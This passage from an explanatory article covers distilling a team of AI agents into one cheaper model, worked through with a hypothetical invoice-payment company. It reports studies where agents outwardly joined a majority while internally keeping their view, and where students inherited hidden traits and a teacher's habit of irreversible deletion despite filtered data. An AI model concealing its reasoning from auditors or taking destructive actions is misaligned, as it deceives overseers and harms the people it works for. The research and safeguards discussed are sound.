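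Some agents that give in to a majority may change only what they write. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of four models and found that agents that had joined the majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. An auditor who read only the messages would think they had been persuaded. Seeing its own earlier answer can help an agent hold its position. When the researchers hid that answer from Qwen3.5-4B, it gave in 89% of the time, up from 8%.

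By contrast, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), whose tests include the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, reports that agents kept their initial option in 92–97% of comparisons. Forcing a peer to disagree raised the rate at which agents changed their option only from 6.4% to 7.7%. Much of this stability could come from agents that agreed from the start and so had no majority to join. But if strong models rarely change their answers, debate won't correct many errors either. The paper recommends giving agents different information or tools but leaves testing this to future work.

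Agents may also change their answers simply because someone asks again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) therefore proposes comparing agents that see their peers' answers with agents that reconsider alone.

The payment company can avoid most of these problems by recording the checker's decision before it reads the matcher's conclusion.

### What an average leaves out

Now suppose that four agents each estimate the probability that an invoice is forged, without consulting each other. Entropy measures the uncertainty in an estimate $q$ in bits:

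$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

It is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at complete certainty. The uncertainty in the group's average estimate, $\bar q$, then splits into two parts,

$$H(\bar q) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(q_m) + D$$

where $M$ is the number of agents and $q_m$ is the estimate of agent $m$. The sum gives the average uncertainty within each agent, and $D$ is the part due to disagreement between them.

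| Four estimates | Average | Total uncertainty | Within agents | Disagreement ($D$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The company should handle these groups differently. If every agent says 50%, the invoice may not contain enough information, and the company should phone the supplier. If two agents are certain of forgery and two are certain of the opposite, someone should read their reasons, because at least two of the agents are badly wrong.

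Ordinary distillation of a group of models trains the student to match their average. The student learns to output 50% for all three invoices in the table, so its output doesn't distinguish them. Training on the majority decision discards even more information, and AgentArk keeps only correct traces, which removes the losing side of a split.

However, $D$ captures only part of a group's ignorance. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that it measures conflict more than ignorance. If the estimates in a large group were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as they might be if nobody had any idea, $D$ would be only 0.28 bits. If all four payment agents confidently cleared the same forgery, $D$ would be 0.

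### Students that keep the spread

In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) trained a single student model to reproduce both the average and the spread of estimates from an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task. For each input, the student outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how the members' estimates are likely to vary.

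With two possible outcomes, there are two parameters, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The average estimate is $\alpha_1/(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$, and a larger sum means the members agree more closely. Parameters of 50 and 50 describe members that all predict about 50%, while parameters of 0.1 and 0.1 describe members that mostly predict close to 0% or 100%. The average is 50% in both cases, but the student can now represent the difference.

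Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln p(\pi^{(im)} \mid x^{(i)};\phi)$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is one of $N$ inputs, $\pi^{(im)}$ is what member $m$ predicted for it, and $\phi$ is the student's weights. Every member's prediction enters the loss separately, so a two-against-two split teaches the student something different from four estimates of 50%.

The table shows results for an ensemble of 100 networks that sort photographs into 100 categories. The last column is the chance that an unfamiliar kind of image gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. The score is disagreement where the system provides it and total uncertainty otherwise.

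| System | Classification errors | Detection of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 30.4% | 75.6% |
| Ensemble | 26.3% | 88.4% |
| Student trained on the average | 28.0% | 73.8% |
| Student trained on the spread | 27.9% | 83.8% |
| Same, with extra images from another dataset | 28.0% | 86.5% |

The two kinds of student were about equally accurate, so an accuracy test wouldn't have shown that one of them had lost the warning signal. The student trained on the average was slightly worse than an ordinary network at detecting unfamiliar images.

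The method has two main weaknesses. The first appeared in an experiment on artificial data, where the ensemble disagreed strongly in some regions far from the student's training examples but the student showed little disagreement there. Malinin and his co-authors had to add training examples from such regions. A student distilled from a payment team would likewise need to train on invoices on which the team disagreed. The second weakness is that real ensembles can disagree in patterns that a Dirichlet distribution can't describe. On unfamiliar images, the student was more uncertain than the ensemble.

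*Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) does not assume a particular pattern of disagreement. Its student model has a shared body that processes the input and a small output section, or head, for each member of the ensemble. One head first learns the ensemble's average. It is then copied, and each copy learns to imitate a different member.

On handwritten digits, Hydra matched its 50-member ensemble, with 98.6% accuracy against 98.5%. On rotated digits, its measure of disagreement was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.29 for the Dirichlet method. But on shifted colour photographs, the Dirichlet method had the smaller error (0.13 against 0.16). Larger heads seemed to help Hydra, but they also make the student bigger.

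Researchers have started to apply similar ideas to language models. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) trains six students in three pairs, and each pair imitates one member of a family of larger models. This reduced the error in estimated uncertainty from 0.33 without training to 0.20, while other distillation methods stayed above 0.30. However, the method produces six models rather than one, and it ranked cases by uncertainty no better than two of the other distillation methods. That ranking determines which invoices a person reviews first.

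*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) adds several small sets of weights to one shared base model and measures how much they disagree about each token. This structure resembles Hydra's and might suit a company that wants several opinions from one deployed model, but the paper doesn't distil a team.

No published method seems to preserve disagreement when distilling a team of agents with roles and tools. One obstacle is that such agents write text and answer different questions. The payment company could ask each agent "pay or hold?" before the agent reads the others' answers, save the probabilities, and train a student with one output per agent. Even if that worked, the student would only predict how the agents would have disagreed, without four independent systems checking the invoice.

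### Choosing which cases a person should see

A company with only one model can look for inconsistency by sampling several answers to the same question. This is simpler than running several models, but it misses errors the model makes every time. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA question, Ding found that the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 36% in a smaller test. Agreement was more useful for saving money, because stopping once the samples agreed took 60% fewer samples without raising the error rate.

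*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of measuring uncertainty with the same number of samples, either ten answers from one model or two from each of five models with seven to nine billion parameters. The single-model score is the average difference in meaning among the model's own answers. The cross-model score adds to this the similarity among the model's own answers minus their similarity to the other models' answers.

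The next table shows accuracy after setting aside the 20% of answers with the highest uncertainty, as a company might do for human review.

| Task | One model sampled ten times | Five models sampled twice |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| German–English translation | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 69.0% | 70.2% |
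| GSM8K (maths) | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 75.0% | 73.0% |

Using several models usually helped, but by three points at most, and on two tasks it did slightly worse. The benefit was clearest for confident mistakes. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, other models disagreed noticeably more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. Disagreement was less useful for summaries, because two good summaries can differ. It is better suited to a decision to pay or hold, which has one right answer.

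The signal was weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for GPT-4o, the less capable model. On short factual questions, the chance that a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one rose from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o.

Comparing a model's answers with those of stronger models may detect its errors better than drawing more samples from it. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, reports that agreement with two large models flagged errors by the small Qwen2.5-7B better than 100 of its own samples did, although Ali chose this analysis after seeing the data. Ali also found disagreement unrelated to knowledge. Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" in 81% of its replies, so it often disagreed with other models when the right answer was a different option. If the payment company's prompt always lists "pay" before "hold", the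 company should test whether reversing the order changes the decisions.

Combining several models helps less when they make the same errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), choosing the answer that different models agreed on solved 56.7% of problems from a mathematics competition, while choosing one model's most common answer solved 36.7%. On GPQA, where the paper's theory predicts the most shared errors, the gain was only 2.6 points and could be due to chance.

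The formula for joint misses can be used to work out the effect on a review queue. Suppose the company processes 10,000 invoices, 50 of them forged, and sends a person every invoice on which two checkers disagree. Each checker misses 20% of forgeries, and they disagree on 2% of honest invoices.

| Correlation between misses | Forgeries both catch | Forgeries sent to a person | Forgeries both miss | Honest invoices sent to a person |
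|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 16 | 2 | 199 |
| 0.6 | 37 | 6 | 7 | 199 |

At the higher correlation, the person reads about 205 invoices and finds six forgeries, but both checkers approve another seven. Spot checks of approved invoices would rarely find those seven among thousands of genuine ones. The company could instead submit a few hundred test forgeries of different kinds, count how many both checkers miss, and calculate $\rho$ before deciding how much to trust the checkers' agreement.

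## Can a distilled model work while the team stays as its check?

A company that has distilled its team of agents can keep the team and use it less. Suppose the payment team costs \$0.70 an invoice and the distilled model costs \$0.10. Running both on every invoice would cost \$0.80, more than the team alone, so the company has to decide which invoices, or which parts of the work, still go to the team.

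### Running both before the switch

A cautious company would start by running the two side by side. The student processes every new invoice, but only the team's decision takes effect, and neither receives the other's output. An employee checks the invoices where their decisions differ.

This quickly exposes common faults, such as a student that holds every invoice in a foreign currency. For rarer faults, a statistical rule of thumb is that an error that never appears in $n$ cases has a true rate below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. So if the student processes 3,000 invoices without making an error that the team avoids, it probably adds fewer than one error per 1,000. The trial would cost \$300 in student runs, plus the employee's time.

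The trial can't reveal errors that the team makes too. If 50 in every 10,000 invoices are forged, the trial's 3,000 invoices will include only about 15 forgeries, so the company should add some of its own. The student also doesn't act during the trial. When it asks for a phone call to a supplier, nobody makes the call, so the trial doesn't show what the student would do with the answer. Testing that requires simulated suppliers and a simulated bank.

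### Distilling only the routine roles

The company could distil the reader and the matcher into one student and leave the checker and the payment gate outside it. *PROGROUTER* (Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, 2026) similarly chooses a model for each step of a workflow instead of one for the whole request.

The checker can then catch a wrong amount or a mismatched order number. It will miss whatever the student leaves out, such as the date of an account change, unless it queries the supplier database itself. The saving is also smaller, because the checker still runs on every invoice.

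The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related precaution called capability gating. Before the agent starts, the company decides which classes of irreversible operations to allow, based on their risk. The limit is blunt, but it can contain the damage when the agent is confidently wrong.

### Rechecking a random sample

Another option is to let the student decide every invoice and rerun a random 5% through the team, which adds \$0.035 per invoice. The harness should draw the sample after the student has decided, so the student can't treat those invoices differently.

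Sampling works well for frequent errors but badly for rare ones. If the student mishandles 2% of invoices, rechecking 5% of its work will find an average of one error per 1,000 invoices processed. If it mishandles 0.1%, the average falls to one per 20,000, by which point the student will have made about 20 errors. A 95% chance of finding at least one error requires about 60,000 invoices, by which point the student will have made about 60. These figures assume that the team catches every error in the invoices it rechecks.

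The company can use the same budget better if it knows which invoices are riskiest. Suppose 2% of invoices name a recently changed account. Rerunning all of those and a random 3% of the rest still comes to about 5% of invoices. The random sample is still necessary because the student may fail in ways nobody predicted.

No one seems to have published a test of random rechecks or side-by-side runs for distilled agents, so the case for both rests on arithmetic like this.

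### Passing on uncertain cases

Better evidence supports sending the team only the cases the student is unsure about. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the teacher and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini as the student. They recorded the teacher on a few hundred tasks and, without training the student, had the harness give it the most similar examples at each step. The student then proposed three actions. If they agreed, the harness carried out the first, and if they differed, the teacher chose the action for that step.

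On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the student succeeded 18% of the time alone, 87% with the examples, and 96% when it could also pass steps to the teacher. The teacher succeeded 89% of the time at about 2.5 times the cost. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate email, calendar and other apps, the combination cost less than a third as much as the teacher but reached only 79% of its accuracy. The teacher was a single model, but a harness could call a team in the same way.

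This design misses errors that the student makes every time. It also needs the warning to come while recovery is still possible, as the survey on uncertainty stresses. If an agent becomes unsure only after it has sent the money, passing the task on is too late to help. An early correction can help with more than one step. In *UOPD* (2026), a teacher replaced a single action at a step where it had little confidence in the student's choice, and the student then did better on later steps that it took alone.

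High uncertainty isn't the ideal trigger, however. In the approach known as learning to defer, a student should pass on a case when

$$L_{\text{student}} > L_{\text{team}} + c$$

where each $L$ is the expected loss if that party decides the case and $c$ is the cost of asking. If a wrong payment costs \$500 and a team run costs \$0.70, asking is worthwhile when the team lowers the chance of an error by more than 0.14 percentage points. If an invoice is so vague that the team would be guessing too, passing it on gains nothing.

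A threshold that works for the teacher may also fail for the student. Suppose a method for estimating success is well calibrated on the team's work, so that cases it rates at 90% succeed 90% of the time. The same estimates are too optimistic when a weaker student gets into situations that the team could have handled but the student can't. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls this the calibration-transfer gap and found no study that measured it over whole runs of a distilled agent. The company would have to measure it on the student's own cases.

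### Christiano's proposal

The idea of a slow group that trains and checks a fast student is older than today's agents. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed it under the name iterated distillation and amplification. He wanted a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to do or judge directly.

The process starts with a person, $H$, and a simple agent, $A_0$. In the amplification step, the person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of the agent, each working on a part. In the distillation step, training produces a faster agent that does what the group did. That agent's copies then become the person's next helpers. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post about the framework, gives the recursion, which in symbols is

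$$A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distil}(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

The group provides the behaviour that the student learns. It is slower than the student but more capable, so it can also evaluate the student during training. On OpenAI's website, Christiano and Amodei describe the method as a way for people to supervise indirectly, and say they had done only preliminary work on it.

The main worry is that errors accumulate. If each distillation adds errors on 1% of cases and nobody corrects them, ten rounds produce errors on about 10%. Errors could also grow faster, because every helper in the next round is a copy of the flawed student. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano lists errors "amplified by amplification" among the obstacles that might defeat his approach.

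One reply is that the team corrects the distilled model. If the team catches four fifths of the new errors in each round, about 2% of cases have errors after ten rounds. This helps less with a flaw that all the agents share, since they may not recognise it. Critics have objected that well-behaved agents may behave badly as a group. Christiano answered that his optimism rests instead on the process not pushing the agents towards bad behaviour. The critics doubt that training towards a goal reliably produces a system with that goal. A third reply is that a person takes part in each round and can stop the process, though this works only if the person can see the problem.

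*Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) uses mathematics from physics to model repeated distillation. In the model, a teacher that recognises hazards well makes the student safer, while the student's limited capacity makes it less safe. The result depends on which effect is stronger, but the model is theoretical and can't show which is stronger in practice.

Errors have only one chance to accumulate when a model is distilled once. The payment company would be repeating the process if it retired the team and later trained a second student on the first student's decisions. It can avoid this by keeping the original team and training on confirmed outcomes, such as which invoices turned out to be forged.

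### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data is an unreliable way to stop a student model from inheriting its teacher's flaws, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then trained a student on the rest. The student started as the same model as the teacher but wasn't given the instruction about the animal. When they asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

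One explanation is that the teacher and student started with the same weights. In that case, a small training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's, on any subject, also tends to move its weights towards the teacher's. The student can then pick up behaviour that doesn't appear in the training text. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started with different weights.

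Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) disputed how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they attributed it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small set of added weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training and in 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

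Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that any restriction on how freely the student can fit the data, not only LoRA, seems to strengthen the effect, and so does more data. On the same 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. This is unwelcome for companies, because small add-ons and large datasets are normal choices.

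A shared starting point isn't strictly necessary either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models that differ from each other in known ways. Among students that named the animal with a higher probability than every control did, the median rise in that probability was 35 percentage points when the teacher and student were the same model. It was 0.8 points when the starting weights and the order of the original training data both differed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen model families in either direction.

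Skills can pass to the student as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. A student based on the same model became 16.8 points more accurate at counting letters after training on those answers, but a student from another model family gained nothing. Complicated traits may not pass so easily. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the prompted version of the effect worked in only one of four models and failed for a belief such as "AI is superior to humans".

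Hidden traits therefore pass most strongly when a company distils a homogeneous team into the team's own model. Using a student from a different model family reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

### Unsafe habits in agent traces

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a potentially damaging habit, deleting things, could pass from one model to another. They trained a teacher, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as generating a report. A filter discarded any plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "wipe". They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining plans.

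The researchers then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity, which it could delete or merely suspend. When it had to commit to a plan immediately, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Students of harmless teachers also did so more often than the original model (6.9% and 16.4%), so the habit explains only part of the gap. A fairer test let agents investigate before acting and carried out their actions in a simulated environment.

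| Model | Runs that ended with something irreversibly destroyed |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to choose reversible actions | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 33.9% |

A stricter filter didn't help. A second model read all 1,200 plans from three repetitions of the experiment and flagged one, and removing it didn't reduce the habit. The student's scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed close to the original model's, so an accuracy test wouldn't have exposed the problem. The student mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions, taking destructive actions in 0–3% of trials in nearly every condition. A payment student with a similar flaw might obey "never pay without a phone call" and still act recklessly where no rule applies.

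The result needs some caution. Dang and colleagues deliberately gave the teacher an extreme habit that no ordinary payment team would have. A test on realistic command-line tasks found too few cases to support a conclusion. They also couldn't identify what carried the habit from teacher to student. The filter may have helped pass it on, since it removed 39–84% of the deleting teacher's plans and so changed which tasks the student saw. With a student from the Qwen family, the destructive rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5% on average, but it fell in one of three training runs.

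### Does good behaviour survive too?

Distillation can make a model less safe even when it is meant to improve safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes student models that became easier to attack after training on a safer model's responses to attacks in several languages. Only 3.1% of the attacks had succeeded against the teacher, o1-mini. The authors hypothesize that the students amplified the teacher's small weaknesses and lost some of their own earlier safety training.

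Two other studies had better results. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) concerns agents that handle a series of similar cases correctly and then repeat the same action in a case where policy forbids it. The payment company has a similar problem, because a forged invoice usually follows many genuine ones. The researchers compared students of a teacher that followed the policy with students of a teacher that made this error, keeping only the actions from both sets of traces. The first teacher's students were fully safe in both test conditions, while the second teacher's students violated the policy in most cases that followed such precedents. The researchers had decided to use the first teacher only if it broke the policy on at most 19 of 384 restricted items.

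In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter student learned safe behaviour from a smaller model trained for safety from the start. The student did best when it was also trained on ordinary instructions. Without them, it became less capable and less resistant to attacks.

A student model can therefore learn safe behaviour if developers choose a teacher that behaves safely and train the student directly for that behaviour. The student is much less likely to learn it from training only on correct payments.

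### Testing the student itself

Good test results for the team and a clean inspection of the training data don't guarantee that the student will behave well. Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations. The payment company could write invoices that its rules don't settle, such as one from a trusted supplier for slightly more than the order, and run them through the team, the student, and the student's model before training. If only the student approves them, the training probably caused the change.

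The tests should cover more than the team's known faults. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. A team that is too lenient about late invoices might produce a student that is too lenient about missing order numbers.

The company should also test the student without the team or the gate, using simulated payments. Luo and colleagues say an evaluation should measure, among other things, whether the student is useful without further teacher support. In a mixed design, this test also matters for safety, because if the gate blocks every bad payment, the payment records look perfect even when the student requests one every day. After the switch, the company can count blocked requests as a warning and repeat the whole set of tests with new forgeries.

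### When the conversion pays for itself

Suppose the conversion costs \$20,000, including training and tests, and the company reruns 5% of invoices through the team. The number of invoices needed to recover the cost is

$$N = \frac{F}{c_T - c_S - s\,c_T - e\,L}$$

where $F$ is the conversion cost, $c_T$ and $c_S$ are the costs of the team and the student per invoice, $s$ is the share rerun, $e$ is the rate of extra undetected errors and $L$ is the loss from each. Without extra errors, the saving is $0.70 - 0.10 - 0.035 = 0.565$ dollars per invoice. If each undetected error costs \$500, the results are:

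| Extra undetected errors | Saving per invoice | Invoices to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | \$0.565 | 35,400 |
| 0.05% | \$0.315 | 63,500 |
| 0.1% | \$0.065 | 307,700 |
| 0.15% | −\$0.185 | Never |

The saving disappears at an extra error rate of 0.113%, or about one invoice in 885. A company can't tell whether the conversion saves money unless it has measured its student's error rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. The 3,000-invoice trial is barely large enough to measure it that precisely, and the random rechecks might not find the first error until the losses had reached \$10,000.

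The calculation is much easier when errors do little harm. Sarukkai and colleagues spent \$29.50 on recording their teacher and saved 3.5 cents per household task, so they broke even after 843 tasks. They had no training to pay for, and a failed task in a simulated kitchen has no real consequences. A student is not always cheaper to run, however. AdaSkill's single agent cost more than the original workflow on one of four tasks.

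Policy changes add another cost when the policy is in the student's weights. Suppose the company handles 60,000 invoices a year and each redistillation costs \$8,000. With no extra errors, the student saves \$33,900 a year and recovers the cost of its conversion in about seven months. Two policy changes a year reduce the annual saving to \$17,900 and extend the payback period to about 13 months. If the policy changes more often than every 14,200 invoices, or roughly every three months, redistilling costs more than the student saves. At an extra error rate of 0.1%, the student saves only \$3,900 a year, less than the cost of one redistillation.

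Until the new student is ready, the team has to handle every invoice that the change affects. The new student also needs the full set of tests, even if the company trains it exactly as it trained the old one. Dang and colleagues trained their student three times with the same settings, and the resulting models chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials.
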